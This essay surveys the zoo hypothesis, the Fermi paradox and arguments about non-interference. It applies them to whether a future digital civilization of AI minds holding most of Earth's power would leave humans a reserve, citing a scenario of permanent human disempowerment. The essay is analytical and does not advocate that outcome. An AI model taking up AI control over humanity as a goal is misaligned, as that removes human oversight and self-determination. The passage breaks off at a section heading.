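# The zoo hypothesis and whether a digital civilization would preserve a human reserve

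## What the zoo hypothesis says and what it is meant to explain

The zoo hypothesis is that advanced extraterrestrial civilizations know of Earth and deliberately leave it alone. The astronomer John A. Ball named it in 1973 and offered it as an answer to what is now called the Fermi paradox, the tension between the expectation that technological life is common and the lack of any evidence of it. If artificial minds come to hold most of the power and resources on Earth, they will have to decide what to leave to biological humans, and some of the reasons that might restrain an old extraterrestrial civilization might restrain them too.

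### The Fermi paradox

Over lunch at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. They had been talking earlier about flying saucers and faster-than-light travel, so they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Fermi published nothing about the puzzle, which the Russian rocket scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had already discussed in the 1930s. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) credits David Viewing with first spelling out the paradox behind Fermi's question, in 1975.

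There is reason to expect other civilizations, because planets are common around stars and the physics and chemistry that allowed life to arise early in Earth's history hold throughout the observable universe. Technology took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth. But the Galaxy's rocky planets are on average about 7 billion years old, so Crawford estimates that, if Earth's pace is typical, the average technological civilization should be some 2.5 billion years ahead of ours.

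Yet there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, an observation so ordinary that astronomers had tended to overlook it. Hart (1975) called it Fact A in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*. He allowed that visitors might have come and gone, but thought the absence of any who stayed to settle needed explaining.

Hart first asked whether the distances between stars could be the reason, and calculated how much fuel a voyage would need. A ship of mass M moving at a tenth of the speed of light (c) has a kinetic energy of about 0.005Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007Fc². If the engine turns a third of that energy into motion, the ship burns a little over twice its own mass to reach cruising speed. Carrying fuel for braking as well brings the total at departure to about nine times its own mass. Hart thought this modest, given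 how abundant hydrogen is.

Hart then estimated how long the Galaxy would take to fill. He assumed that one species sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars and that each colony eventually sends out its own. With no pause between trips, the frontier advances at a tenth of the speed of light and crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each pause lasts about as long as a voyage, the time roughly doubles. Hart rounded up to 2 million years, while the Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, or 5,000 times that. A lack of time could therefore explain why nobody has reached Earth only if the first spacefaring species took about 10 billion years to appear and humans followed within 2 million. Hart thought that would be a remarkable coincidence.

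Other estimates of the time needed to fill the galaxy are longer, but they barely change the conclusion. Eric Jones of Los Alamos calculated 60 million years, as the scientist and novelist David Brin reports in *Xenology*. *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković's 2009 review of the literature, gives a range of one million to 100 million years. Earth is 4.46 billion years old, so even if each wave of settlement took 100 million years, there would have been time for more than forty of them since Earth formed.

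Hart concluded that humans are probably the first civilization in the Galaxy. He first had to rule out four other kinds of explanation: that space travel is infeasible, that extraterrestrials have chosen not to come, that they have not had time, and that they came but are not here now. He put the zoo hypothesis among the explanations by choice, which he called sociological, and thought all of these were weak because a choice may not last or be shared by other civilizations. The inhabitants of a planet of Vega might have preferred spiritual contemplation to space travel in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might not, and the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius and Altair need not share that preference. Similarly, Earth can remain a wildlife preserve only if every civilization able to reach it follows the same rule of restraint and keeps following it. The need for this uniformity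 of motive is still the standard objection to the hypothesis.

Crawford uses a calculation to separate the silence of the sky from the untouched state of Earth, two facts that discussions of the paradox often conflate. The Drake equation estimates the number of civilizations now existing as a product of several factors. Crawford sets every factor except the last, a civilization's lifetime, as high as possible, so that one new civilization arises in the Galaxy every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 exist at any moment, the nearest is probably several thousand light-years away, and present searches could easily have missed it. The sky could therefore seem silent even if civilizations arise often. But the same assumptions imply that about 10 billion civilizations have existed over the Galaxy's history, roughly one for every ten stars. It is much harder to explain why none of them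 ever took Earth for its own purposes, and Crawford thinks this is what makes the paradox serious.

### Ball's proposal

Ball published his answer, *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), two years before Hart and Viewing wrote. He supposed that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that it seems not to interact with humans because it has set them aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". Universe Today lists assumptions he identified in the thinking of the time: life emerges wherever conditions are right, there are many such places, and extraterrestrials exist without humans being aware of them. Many people also assumed that the extraterrestrials want to talk. Ball thought this unlikely and called his own idea its antithesis (quoted in IFLScience, *The Zoo Hypothesis*). He predicted that humans will never find the extraterrestrials because "they do not want to be found" and have the technology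 to make sure of it (quoted in Nielsen 2015, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*).

He returned to the subject twelve years later with a wider view of the alternatives. Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, compared the puzzle to an old one in cosmology. That the night sky is dark is a commonplace, yet the cosmology of the early nineteenth century implied a sky as bright as the surface of a star, so something in that cosmology was wrong. Human unawareness of anyone else might turn out to be a commonplace of the same sort. He sorted the possible explanations into ten categories, which run roughly from the least to the greatest involvement of others in human affairs:

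1. There are no other civilizations, or none as advanced as humanity.
2. Others exist but are primitive, and do not know that humans are here.
3. Others are at about the human level, suspect that humans exist, and might like to talk.
4. Others know about humans and would talk if they could attract their attention.
5. Others know about humans and do not care.
6. A few of their scientists are discreetly studying humans.
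7. They are studying humans in some detail, but inconspicuously.
8. They study humans and now and then meddle.
9. Humanity is an experiment in their laboratory.
10. A supernatural god exists.

Categories 6 and 7 are the zoo hypothesis. Ball rejected category 1 because he saw nothing unique about Earth. He thought categories 2 to 4, the popular views among radio astronomers, badly underestimated what an older civilization could do. The Sun, the planets and humanity are all conspicuous, and humans will surely catalogue the Galaxy's living worlds as soon as they can, so he saw no reason to expect less of other civilizations. He placed the last three categories outside science because, if someone is meddling in human affairs, no experimental result can be trusted, including any that might bear on the meddling. He added that an unscientific hypothesis is not necessarily wrong.

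That leaves category 5 as the zoo hypothesis's nearest rival. Ball called it a likely answer but a very unpopular one, since people like to think they are interesting. It is also simpler than the zoo hypothesis because it requires no policy of protection, only that humans pose no threat and have nothing the others want.

Indifference does not easily explain the long record of life on Earth, though. Brin points out that for some two billion years the planet held only primitive single-celled organisms. Even without landing colonists, visitors in that period would have changed everything if they had been careless with their garbage or their latrine, and indifferent visitors would have had little reason to be tidy. So category 5 works best if almost nobody ever came, but then whatever kept them away explains most of the record. A zoo explains the lack of contamination more directly, but it requires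 assuming a keeper. Ball suspected that the truth was most likely some mixture, with one civilization watching and another too primitive to know there was anything to watch.

### Variants

Before Ball named the zoo hypothesis, Tsiolkovsky suggested that extraterrestrials keep humanity in quarantine so that its culture can develop independently. Later writers have proposed different keepers, purposes or methods.

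In the paper that set out the paradox, Viewing thought there were two possible resolutions. Either intelligence is much rarer than people believe, or Earth lies in a volume of space that someone has kept in a natural state. Crawford reluctantly agrees that few other explanations remain. He and Dirk Schulze-Makuch have summed up this argument as "the zoo hypothesis or nothing".

*The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) gave its name to the absence of evidence for extraterrestrial civilizations. According to Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), Brin's survey treated the zoo as one form of quarantine, with the Solar System as a nature preserve whose inhabitants do not know that anyone is observing them. The paper ends with the image of a nursery in which adults speak softly so as not to disturb the infant's dreaming. Crawford suggests "nursery hypothesis" as a better label for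 Brin's version, which he takes to be Brin's preferred explanation. The closing paragraphs, reprinted in Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984), make that doubtful. In them, Brin finds that only two hypotheses both fit the observations and provide a single common cause: machines that destroy young civilizations, and settlers who ruin the worlds they occupy. He then offers the nursery as a possibility.

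Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis of 1987 emphasizes agreement between civilizations. Ćirković describes both it and Ball's hypothesis as a uniform policy among advanced civilizations of avoiding any contact with newcomers to the "Galactic Club", a single group of civilizations that share and enforce common rules. Steven Soter's cosmic quarantine hypothesis of 2005 is closer to policing. *Fermi Paradox review article* (2009), a blog post, summarizes it as a benign super-civilization blocking aggressive expansion by others. Earth would then be protected by a general rule against conquest, even if nobody took any particular interest in humans.

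In the laboratory hypothesis, Ball's category 9, extraterrestrials experiment on Earth instead of merely watching it. The most extreme proposal is Stephen Baxter's planetarium hypothesis of 2001, in which a civilization able to manipulate matter and energy on the scale of a galaxy has surrounded humans with an illusion that includes the empty universe astronomers observe.

*Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) draws the boundary differently from Ball. It counts occasional meddling and the laboratory as weakened variants of the zoo, on the ground that in all of them the observers are something like scientists in search of knowledge. But a being that experiments on humans shows very little restraint, so it helps to ask what each supposed keeper refrains from doing.

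### Three kinds of restraint

*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) gives a common definition of the hypothesis, which is that one or more civilizations know of humanity and can reach it, but have decided not to disturb it or even make their existence known. This combines several decisions: non-appropriation (not taking the weaker party's territory and resources), non-contact (not communicating with it or acting on it), and concealment (hiding one's existence from it).

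A civilization could leave a species its territory, avoid interfering with it, or hide from it without doing all three. A park ranger takes none of the wolves' land and may never interfere with them, but makes no effort to hide. In Baxter's planetarium hypothesis, the builders hide completely and leave humans their planet, but control everything humans see beyond it. In the laboratory hypothesis, the laboratory's owners also hide, but act on their subjects as they please.

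The zoo hypothesis needs all three because it has to explain three observations. First, humans exist with their evolutionary history intact, which would not be the case if another civilization had appropriated Earth. Second, no scientist has found persuasive evidence of messages, visitors or intrusion in the history of life, which would exist if others had left the planet to its inhabitants but felt free to communicate or interfere. Third, in Ćirković's broad statement of the paradox, no civilization is detectable from Earth by any means, including through engineering works large enough to be visible across interstellar distances. A civilization that kept off Earth and sent it nothing, but built and broadcast without regard for who might be looking, would sooner or later be detected.

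Concealment is the least secure of the three requirements. The case for it depends on searches having found nothing, and Crawford thinks these searches are far from complete. A short-lived civilization several thousand light-years away would not need to hide. Zookeepers, however, must be close enough to watch Earth, or have instruments that are, and must last long enough to keep others out. If they exist, their invisibility needs an explanation, and deliberate hiding is the obvious one. Concealment is also the part of the hypothesis that has most damaged its scientific standing. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) divides the zoo hypothesis into a testable and an untestable form, defines the untestable form by wilful concealment, and sets that form aside as a distraction.

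### From the zoo to a human reserve

A digital civilization is a society of artificial or uploaded minds that holds most of the power and resources. An uploaded mind is a person's mind running as software, while an artificial mind has no human original. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) discuss a future in which humans share the world with various kinds of digital minds, some perhaps sentient, and warn that current human norms may not always fit. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers machines with conscious experiences, desires and the capacity to decide for themselves, which could have moral claims of their own. The definition used here applies whether or not the digital minds are conscious.

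A human reserve is territory and resources that a digital civilization leaves to biological humans. *Sanctuary for Humans*, an online essay, proposes a reserve on the scale of the Earth or the Solar System. It argues that the reachable universe could contain a septillion (10^24) star systems, so giving up one would be a small sacrifice. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a scenario in which AI systems let humans survive, but humans don't regain control. It argues that humans would probably not let an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took very few resources and was completely safe, and that AI systems that learned from human data might come to regard humans in much the same way.

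Such a reserve requires less of its keeper than a zoo does. Concealment would be unnecessary, since humans would already know of the minds they had built. Non-contact would be largely optional. A digital civilization could trade with the people in the reserve, treat their illnesses or answer their questions without it ceasing to be a reserve. Some limit on interference would have to remain, or the reserve would become Ball's laboratory. But non-appropriation is the indispensable condition, because there is no reserve unless some land, energy and materials stay in human hands.

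In another respect, a human reserve is harder to argue for than Ball's zoo. Ball could suppose that humans have nothing extraterrestrials want, because the extraterrestrials came from elsewhere and had the rest of the Galaxy to use. A digital civilization would begin on Earth and, at least for a time, would want the same power stations and mines that humans use. It could therefore take what humans depend on even if it were as indifferent to them as the civilizations in Ball's category 5, which leave humans alone.

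The reasoning also runs in opposite directions in the two cases. Proponents of the zoo hypothesis start from an apparent restraint, an Earth that nobody has taken, and infer a motive for it. With a digital civilization there is no restraint to observe yet, so we have to start from motives such minds might have and ask whether these are strong and lasting enough to produce it. Writers on the zoo hypothesis have spent half a century proposing reasons why the powerful might leave the weak alone. The question is which of those reasons would lead a digital civilization to leave humans a reserve, and which apply only between civilizations around different stars.

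## The reasons given for leaving a younger civilization alone

An older civilization might leave a younger one alone for its own benefit or for the younger one's. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) distinguishes a selfish civilization, which gives intrinsic value only to its own interests, from a universalist one, which values the same thing equally wherever it occurs. A selfish civilization will spare another civilization as long as it is useful or harmless. Ball argued that if extraterrestrials could easily destroy humans and have not, then humans are either worth more alive or not much in the way.

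Equal concern for others does not by itself lead a universalist civilization to leave them alone. If such a civilization values life, Baum and colleagues note, it will try to maximize the total amount of life, no matter whose. It might then decide that the Solar System could hold far more life than it does now. So even a universalist civilization needs a further reason to think that isolation does good. *Spatio-Temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis* (2011) lists the usual reasons: humans may be too primitive, interference may be dangerous, or humans may be interesting to study. Whether any of these supports non-appropriation, non-contact or concealment depends on what else is assumed.

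### Knowledge that contact would spoil

Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, reasoned about travel times much as Hart had and concluded that the Galaxy is either essentially empty of technological civilizations or extensively colonized. If a search found no signals, one possibility would be that the colonists are not attempting overt contact and do not use a simple code to message one another.

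Their reason for such silence concerns knowledge. In a passage that Ball quotes, they wrote that complete contact, in which a superior civilization made its store of knowledge available to humans, "would abort [our] further development". With its unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

1. An old civilization can find energy and raw materials in many places, so a young one's planet is not worth much to it as territory.
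2. A young civilization may come up with ideas that the old one does not have.
3. If the old civilization hands over everything it knows, the young one will absorb this instead of producing anything new.
4. An old civilization that wants new ideas should therefore keep its knowledge to itself, at least for a time.

The second premise is hard to reconcile with Ball's claim that advanced civilizations already know almost everything, though he endorsed the argument. If he is right, humans are unlikely to surprise them in physics or chemistry. Humans could still supply variety, such as their own music, mathematics done in an unusual order, or a political history that happened nowhere else. The argument therefore works only for a civilization that cares how others reach their ideas, as well as whether the ideas are correct.

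The conclusion is also narrower than the zoo hypothesis needs. Kuiper and Morris were describing the transfer of a whole store of knowledge, and a short greeting would transfer almost none of it. Their argument for withholding knowledge extends to full non-contact and concealment only if learning that an older civilization exists would itself change what humans think about. That is plausible, since scientists who knew that the answers existed elsewhere might focus on asking for them. Non-appropriation follows more easily because humans need a planet to live on if they are to keep producing ideas. But this protects only the territory they need. An older civilization could mine the outer Solar System without affecting human thought, provided nobody on Earth noticed.

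### Fogg's interdict

Another difficulty is that Earth had no ideas to offer for most of its history. The physicist Stephen Webb, in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens*, objects that the zoo hypothesis does not explain why nobody settled Earth when it held only single-celled organisms. An ethically advanced civilization that respected intelligent beings might see no reason to respect microbes.

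Martyn Fogg proposed an answer to this in his 1987 interdict hypothesis. As Webb recounts it, Fogg built a simple model of how the Galaxy's early civilizations arose, expanded and interacted. With plausible parameter values, the Galaxy filled quickly. Some values produced a few species with large empires, and others many small empires. But whatever values Fogg chose, civilizations had colonized the Galaxy before the Solar System formed.

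Fogg then argued that once nearly every star supports intelligent life, the urge to expand fades, and civilizations solve the problems of aggression, territoriality and population growth. Intelligent species mix until they are spread fairly evenly through the Galaxy. Fogg called this age of communication the steady-state era and argued that it has already lasted billions of years.

Fogg thought that knowledge is the most valuable resource in such an era, and a planet with life is an irreplaceable source of it. He estimated that 0.6% of stars have such a planet, so civilizations would give up little by leaving them alone. They might not even need those stars. Isaac Asimov had suggested that travelers living in space arks could do without planets, which would let them use any star. They might prefer bright O-type stars and pass by stars like the Sun.

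Finally, because the civilizations of the steady-state era are in contact, they can turn a private interest into a common agreement not to interfere with planets that already have life. William Newman and Carl Sagan had called such a body of rules a Codex Galactica. In Fogg's account, a visitor found primitive organisms on Earth billions of years ago, and the Solar System has been off limits ever since.

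The model supports only the claim that the Galaxy filled early. The claim that expansion then stopped is an assumption about motives. If the Galaxy has 100 billion stars, Fogg's 0.6% comes to 600 million living planets. A civilization might learn a great deal from the first few thousand, but it is hard to believe that it would learn as much from each of the last hundred million. Any group that settled its share of these planets would also gain an advantage over groups that did not. Fogg's conclusion holds only if no group is still competing for that kind of advantage, or if the others can keep settlers out with reasonable effort.

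Webb is more troubled by the agreement. He doubts that alien minds could understand one another well enough to reach one, or could maintain it across a galaxy where no message travels faster than light. The stars also move relative to one another as the Galaxy rotates. Fifty million years ago the Sun might have been among civilizations that observed the agreement strictly, and it might now be entering a region where the civilizations have lost interest in it. Other members of the Galactic Club could not find out quickly and could do little about it.

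If Fogg's premises are true, though, they make a strong case for non-appropriation. They also support non-contact, because once visitors alter a planet, they can no longer observe what would have happened there without them. The case for concealment is weaker. Visitors don't need to hide from bacteria, and even once a planet has astronomers, hiding every trace of civilizations that fill the Galaxy is, as Webb says, a different matter from putting the planet under interdict.

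### Harm, dependence and the value of discovery

The most common ethical argument is that contact damages the weaker culture and that it is wrong to cause such damage needlessly, so a stronger civilization should keep its distance. The evidence that contact does damage comes mainly from encounters between human societies, many of which ended disastrously for the weaker side.

Ball agreed that cultural interaction often destroys the lesser culture but saw little danger of this happening to humanity. He argued that cultures interact this way only if they are close enough in development to exchange memes, the ideas and habits that pass from one mind to another. He also cited the competitive exclusion principle in biology, by which species can destroy one another when they compete directly for the same resources. There may be no civilization in the Galaxy similar enough to humanity to exchange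 memes or compete for resources with it. Contact with a far more advanced one might be much less dramatic, and might already be under way without humans understanding it.

This is a serious objection to arguing from colonial history, because European settlers wanted the same farmland as the people they displaced. But it is hard to reconcile with Ball's other reason for silence. He feared that contact would make humans perpetual pupils, which assumes that an advanced civilization could teach them. If the gap is too wide for ideas to cross, humans can't be overwhelmed or taught. One could reply that a patient teacher can simplify things on purpose, while accidental damage requires the two sides to be more alike. In that case the danger comes from deliberate help, and an advanced civilization could avoid it by being careful about what it taught.

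Ball's worry about pupils is a separate argument, which holds even if contact destroys nothing. Discovering something is worth more than learning it from someone else, and humans in contact with an older civilization would have little left to discover. A considerate civilization would therefore stay quiet for their sake. Ball said he would rather do research than absorb what others already knew, and thought that avoiding overt interaction was probably good for both sides. Tsiolkovsky wanted humanity quarantined for a more ambitious reason, so that it could evolve to a state of perfection.

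The pleasure of discovery matters more to some people than to others. A research astronomer may want to work out the nature of dark matter unaided, while the parent of a child with leukemia would probably accept a cure from anyone. An older civilization could satisfy both by sharing medicine but not physics, or by asking people what they wanted to know. The value of discovery is therefore a reason to teach selectively. It is a reason for the older civilization to hide its existence only if knowing that someone else has the answers would spoil the search.

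### Metalaw and the Prime Directive

Lawyers were discussing how to treat extraterrestrials well before Ball wrote. In 1956 the space lawyer Andrew Haley coined the term metalaw. *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations* (Freitas, 1977) defines it as the study and development of a workable system of laws for all human relations with alien intelligences.

Haley began with the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would wish to be treated, but thought it would fail between species. Two intelligent species are bound to differ in body, mind and society, so treatment that one would welcome might destroy the other. Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New ‘Prime Directive’* (2012) gives his replacement: "Do unto others as they would have you do unto them." Robert Freitas's *Xenology*, a different work from Brin's of the same name, calls this the Great Rule of metalaw. Time reported that Haley explained the idea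 to the International Astronautical Congress in Rome, telling delegates that travelers might meet intelligent beings "different in kind".

Haley also proposed a rule for explorers, which Freitas reproduces. It forbids anyone to visit an inhabited area until they have made intelligible contact and an authority is satisfied that neither side faces a physical or psychological hazard. In 1958 Haley wrote that it would be better to destroy mankind than to violate metalaw.

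Haley's rule clearly supports non-appropriation, since few species would want to lose their planet, but it doesn't support the concealment that the zoo hypothesis requires. The rule for explorers forbids landing before talking, so it assumes that the two sides will talk. A civilization that followed it would send humans a message from a safe distance and wait for a reply.

Freitas, as quoted by Centauri Dreams, objected that the Great Rule is hard to apply because finding out what others want requires some interaction with them, and the interaction may itself do damage. This is less of a problem for zookeepers, who by hypothesis have been watching for a long time, than for explorers arriving at a planet they know nothing about. Humans have broadcast by radio for about a century, and anyone who could decode the broadcasts would know a good deal about human wishes without having to ask.

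The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan developed metalaw further in the 1960s. He based it on Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow, and derived eleven more specific rules from it. Freitas replied that the principle cannot work between beings with very different orders of awareness, any more than it can guide human dealings with beehives or termite mounds. A Kantian would probably answer that the comparison is unfair because the principle covers any being that can act on reasons, and humans would still belong to that group after meeting a more intelligent civilization. But a civilization with kinds of awareness that humans lack might define that group differently, and humans could not use Kant's argument to prevent this.

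The popular statement of non-interference is *Star Trek*'s Prime Directive, which forbids the United Federation of Planets to interfere with the natural development of other civilizations, particularly those that have not yet invented faster-than-light travel. Webb remarks that the characters broke it more often than they kept it because the writers needed plots. The Directive rests on the premises already described, that contact harms weaker cultures and that a culture's own development has value. It supports concealment as well as non-contact, because learning of the Federation would itself affect a less advanced people's development.

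Stories about a quarantined Earth are older still. They became a staple of the magazine *Astounding* in the 1950s under its editor John Campbell. According to Webb, extraterrestrials were protecting humanity in some of them, but more often humanity was the threat. A civilization that isolates humans because they are dangerous need not respect their culture, and would have no reason to continue the quarantine if it found an easier way to make them harmless.

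### Cambias's objection

The science fiction writer James Cambias thinks secret observation is wrong even when the observers mean well. In his novel *A Darkling Sea*, a star-faring species called the Sholen does not interfere with the intelligent natives of an ocean world and insists that human scientists do the same. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024) quotes him describing such policies as "a mix of outrageous arrogance and equally overblown self-loathing". The arrogance lies in ignoring what the people under study want.

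Cambias compares two visitors. One introduces himself, offers to talk and promises to leave if asked, which Cambias regards as dealing with equals. The other hides his existence while he watches, which Cambias regards as behaving like a scientist with bacteria. He argues that better technology gives nobody the right to treat others this way.

*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) suggests that the zoo hypothesis is unpopular partly because it compromises human dignity. Disliking a hypothesis is not evidence that it is false, and a selfish civilization studying humans would not care whether they felt insulted. Cambias's objection matters when the supposed reason for restraint is respect. A civilization that hides from humans out of respect for their independence has decided, without consulting them, what their independence requires. His objection counts against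 concealment and permanent non-contact, but not against non-appropriation, because a visitor who leaves when asked takes nothing.

Several readers of Centauri Dreams defended the watchers. One argued that even friendly contact can do harm. If a visitor gives fire to one tribe, that tribe's neighbors may suffer, and any side in a war might claim the visitor as proof that its cause is just. Another noted that less advanced peoples killed both Magellan and Captain Cook, so a visitor might be careful for its own safety. A third observed that humans do not ask animals whether they wish to live in zoos. This last reply somewhat supports Cambias's complaint that the watchers treat humans like creatures that cannot be asked.

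A better defense is that contact cannot be undone. Cambias's polite visitor can leave when told to, but he cannot restore a world in which nobody knew about him. A civilization that stays silent can still make contact later, which is a reason to wait when it is unclear what people want. But anyone who dies in the meantime never gets the choice.

Humanity may also have asked for contact already. Some people have sent messages to the stars, and *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* describes a website, led by the late Allen Tough, that invited any extraterrestrials reading it to get in touch. The watchers could reply that a few enthusiasts do not speak for humanity, and that others on Earth oppose sending messages for fear of hostile listeners. By that reasoning, though, if enough people agreed to ask for contact, respect for human choices would require the watchers to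 answer.

### The duty to help

In *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?*, Tough, who taught at the University of Toronto, accepted that advanced extraterrestrials might be observing humanity unobtrusively, but thought they probably wanted to give significant help. He distinguished three kinds of help: stepping in immediately to avert a disaster such as nuclear war, working over many years to make serious dangers less likely, and improving parts of life that are not dangerous.

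Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* defends the principle behind this expectation. Anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so, however far away it is. A civilization that could cross interstellar space could presumably have stopped the Black Death with little sacrifice. Either no such civilization was watching, or one was watching and did not care, or it thought that intervening would sacrifice something of comparable importance.

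An ethical version of the zoo hypothesis has to defend the last possibility. Religious thinkers face a similar problem when they explain why a good God permits suffering, and one of their answers is that people need real hardship to develop. John Stuart Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) makes a similar argument about politics, that liberty given to a people by outsiders will not last because they have not shown that they value it enough to win it themselves. This is reasonable for political institutions but does not apply to smallpox, since a cure would not have made anyone's liberty less real. Mill also thought that his rule held only between civilized nations and not toward peoples he called barbarians, while the Prime Directive is supposed to apply to just that kind of unequal relationship.

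Metalaw ranks the duty to leave another species alone above the duty to help it. Fasan called helping another species an ethical principle, not a legal one. A civilization could therefore obey the law by leaving humans alone and still be open to criticism for not helping them.

Extinction is a harder case for non-intervention than suffering. Nielsen imagines that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 ended in a full nuclear exchange, and that a visitor arrives much later to find radioactive craters where the largest cities stood. The visitor can see that the dead civilization had just put its first people into orbit and was close to becoming spacefaring. If someone had been watching in 1962, respect for independent development would have been a poor reason to allow the war, because the war ended that development. Kuiper and Morris's argument would have been a poor reason too, since a dead civilization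 produces no new ideas. So most of the reasons for leaving humans alone include an exception for saving them from extinction, whether or not the reasons' proponents say so.

Help in such an emergency could be hidden. A reader of Centauri Dreams suggested that hidden interventions might be the best way to keep a culture from destroying itself, but also recalled the plot of Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which extraterrestrials raise the intelligence of some dying man-apes whose descendants then threaten one another with nuclear weapons. Humans could not tell a secret rescue from good luck, so humanity's survival of the Cold War is no evidence either way. The failure to prevent ordinary suffering is more informative, because it fits a curious or indifferent keeper much better than a kind one, unless the kind keeper is convinced that helping would do greater harm.

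### When protection should end

Most versions of the zoo hypothesis treat the isolation as temporary. According to Centauri Dreams, in one of Brin's forms of quarantine the watchers wait until a species is mature enough to join them. Centauri Dreams' *To Join the ‘Galactic Club’* (2010) describes David Schwartzman's similar view. Schwartzman rejects the idea that advanced civilizations are unaware of Earth, because even a single civilization that began expanding billions of years ago could have placed surveillance stations throughout the Galaxy. He concludes that the club of advanced civilizations is avoiding humans, who might one day deserve to join.

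Baum and colleagues list some tests that the watchers might apply. The technological ones include starting to send messages to other stars, or discovering how to travel at the speed of light. The social ones include sustainable development and international unity. The Earth in one of Nielsen's scenarios would be well on its way to passing a technological test but would fail a social one. His imaginary observer returns about fifty years after 1962, this time to an Earth that avoided the war. Two of its spacecraft have left the Solar System and computers are everywhere, but the civilization still can't coordinate action on a planetary scale.

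The right test for ending the isolation depends on why it began. If the purpose was to contain a dangerous species, the isolation should end when humans become safe or too capable to contain. If the purpose was to prevent harm to humans, it should end when they could withstand contact, but the older civilization may be advancing too, so the gap might never close. A civilization that wanted new ideas from humans would wait until they had few left to offer. If Cambias is right, the isolation should have ended as soon as humans could say what they wanted.

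Another drawback of a secret test is that nobody can try to pass it or appeal the result. James Deardorff's "leaky embargo" would lessen this problem by preparing humans gradually. As Webb describes it, benevolent extraterrestrials avoid official contact but appear to individuals whom scientists and governments are unlikely to believe. Webb considers the proposal too unscientific even to be called a scenario. It would at least give humans some warning, which an isolated people might need before their isolation ends.

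Hiding from humans and leaving Earth unsettled also need not last equally long. Amri Wandel of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, whose work Centauri Dreams discusses, points out that humanity's industrial period has lasted only a few centuries. If the watchers began to hide only when humans became able to detect them, concealment might be a brief precaution that ends in contact once humans reach some later level of technology. One of the site's readers replied that someone must have kept settlers off Earth for its entire history, or they would be living here now instead of humans. Hiding for a few centuries might require only one cautious neighbor, but the ban on settlement would have had to bind every civilization within reach for billions of years, most of them before there was anyone on Earth to respect.

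## Simulations of whether many civilizations could keep one rule

For a ban on settling Earth to last billions of years, every civilization able to reach the planet would have needed to share the same motive. If 500 civilizations could reach it and each independently had a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them would comply is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. For a 50% chance that all 500 comply, each would need a 99.86% chance of complying.

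Keeping the rule is also harder the longer it must last. A single civilization that reconsiders it every million years, with a 99.9% chance of keeping it each time, has only about a 1% chance of keeping it for the roughly 4.5 billion years since Earth formed.

Both calculations assume that civilizations decide independently. If all 500 copied one leader, they would all comply or all defect, and the chance of full compliance would return to 99%. Motives might also be similar if only patient civilizations survive long enough to travel between stars. So the zoo hypothesis needs something that aligns the motives of civilizations thousands of light-years apart. Most of the simulations test one candidate, an early civilization that passed its rule on to the others.

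### The monocultural fallacy

Hart objected that a choice may not last or be shared. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of applying an explanation that might fit one culture of one species to every culture of every species throughout the Galaxy's history. Their examples include the explanations that species prefer not to travel, that they destroy themselves, and that they refuse to let immature species join an interstellar club. One could reply that only a few spacefaring species have ever arisen, so the explanation has to hold only a few times. Wright and colleagues answer that this amounts to accepting Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare.

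Crawford objects to the zoo hypothesis because he sees no reason why many civilizations would all keep the same rules for the zoo. He therefore leans toward the second option in "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", which is that technological civilizations have been very rare.

The argument for expansion requires only one civilization to expand, while the zoo hypothesis requires every one to hold back, so the argument does not commit the same fallacy, even though it can appear to. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) claims that once AI systems can run a self-extending industry beyond the home planet, sending probes to other stars becomes so useful and cheap that not every civilization will refuse.

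Ivliev's estimates also suggest that defection might take few resources. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station generates in half a day. A civilization that launched one probe a year could reach each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years in about 10,000 years, plus travel time. A small faction might have the resources to do that, so a civilization that wanted to comply would have to restrain its own members as well.

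### A first civilization with a long head start

Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, considered a Galaxy in which every civilization follows the lead of one distinguished predecessor. He drew their arrival times from a bell curve. Very few civilizations arise early and most arise near the middle of the curve, so the gap between the first and the second is usually much longer than the gaps between later ones.

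In Hair's simulations, the first civilization could have the Galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years. Duncan Forgan, an astronomer then at the University of Edinburgh, repeated the simulation 10,000 times instead of Hair's 100 and found a longest head start of about 2 billion years. That head start is not typical, since more runs turn up rarer extremes.

Either head start is ample time for sending messages. Most of these models put civilizations in a region roughly 20 kiloparsecs wide, which light crosses in about 65,000 years. A civilization alone for 300 million years could send a message across it more than 4,000 times. But that civilization might no longer exist when the others arise, or they might not do as it asks.

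### Forgan's test of the chain of culture

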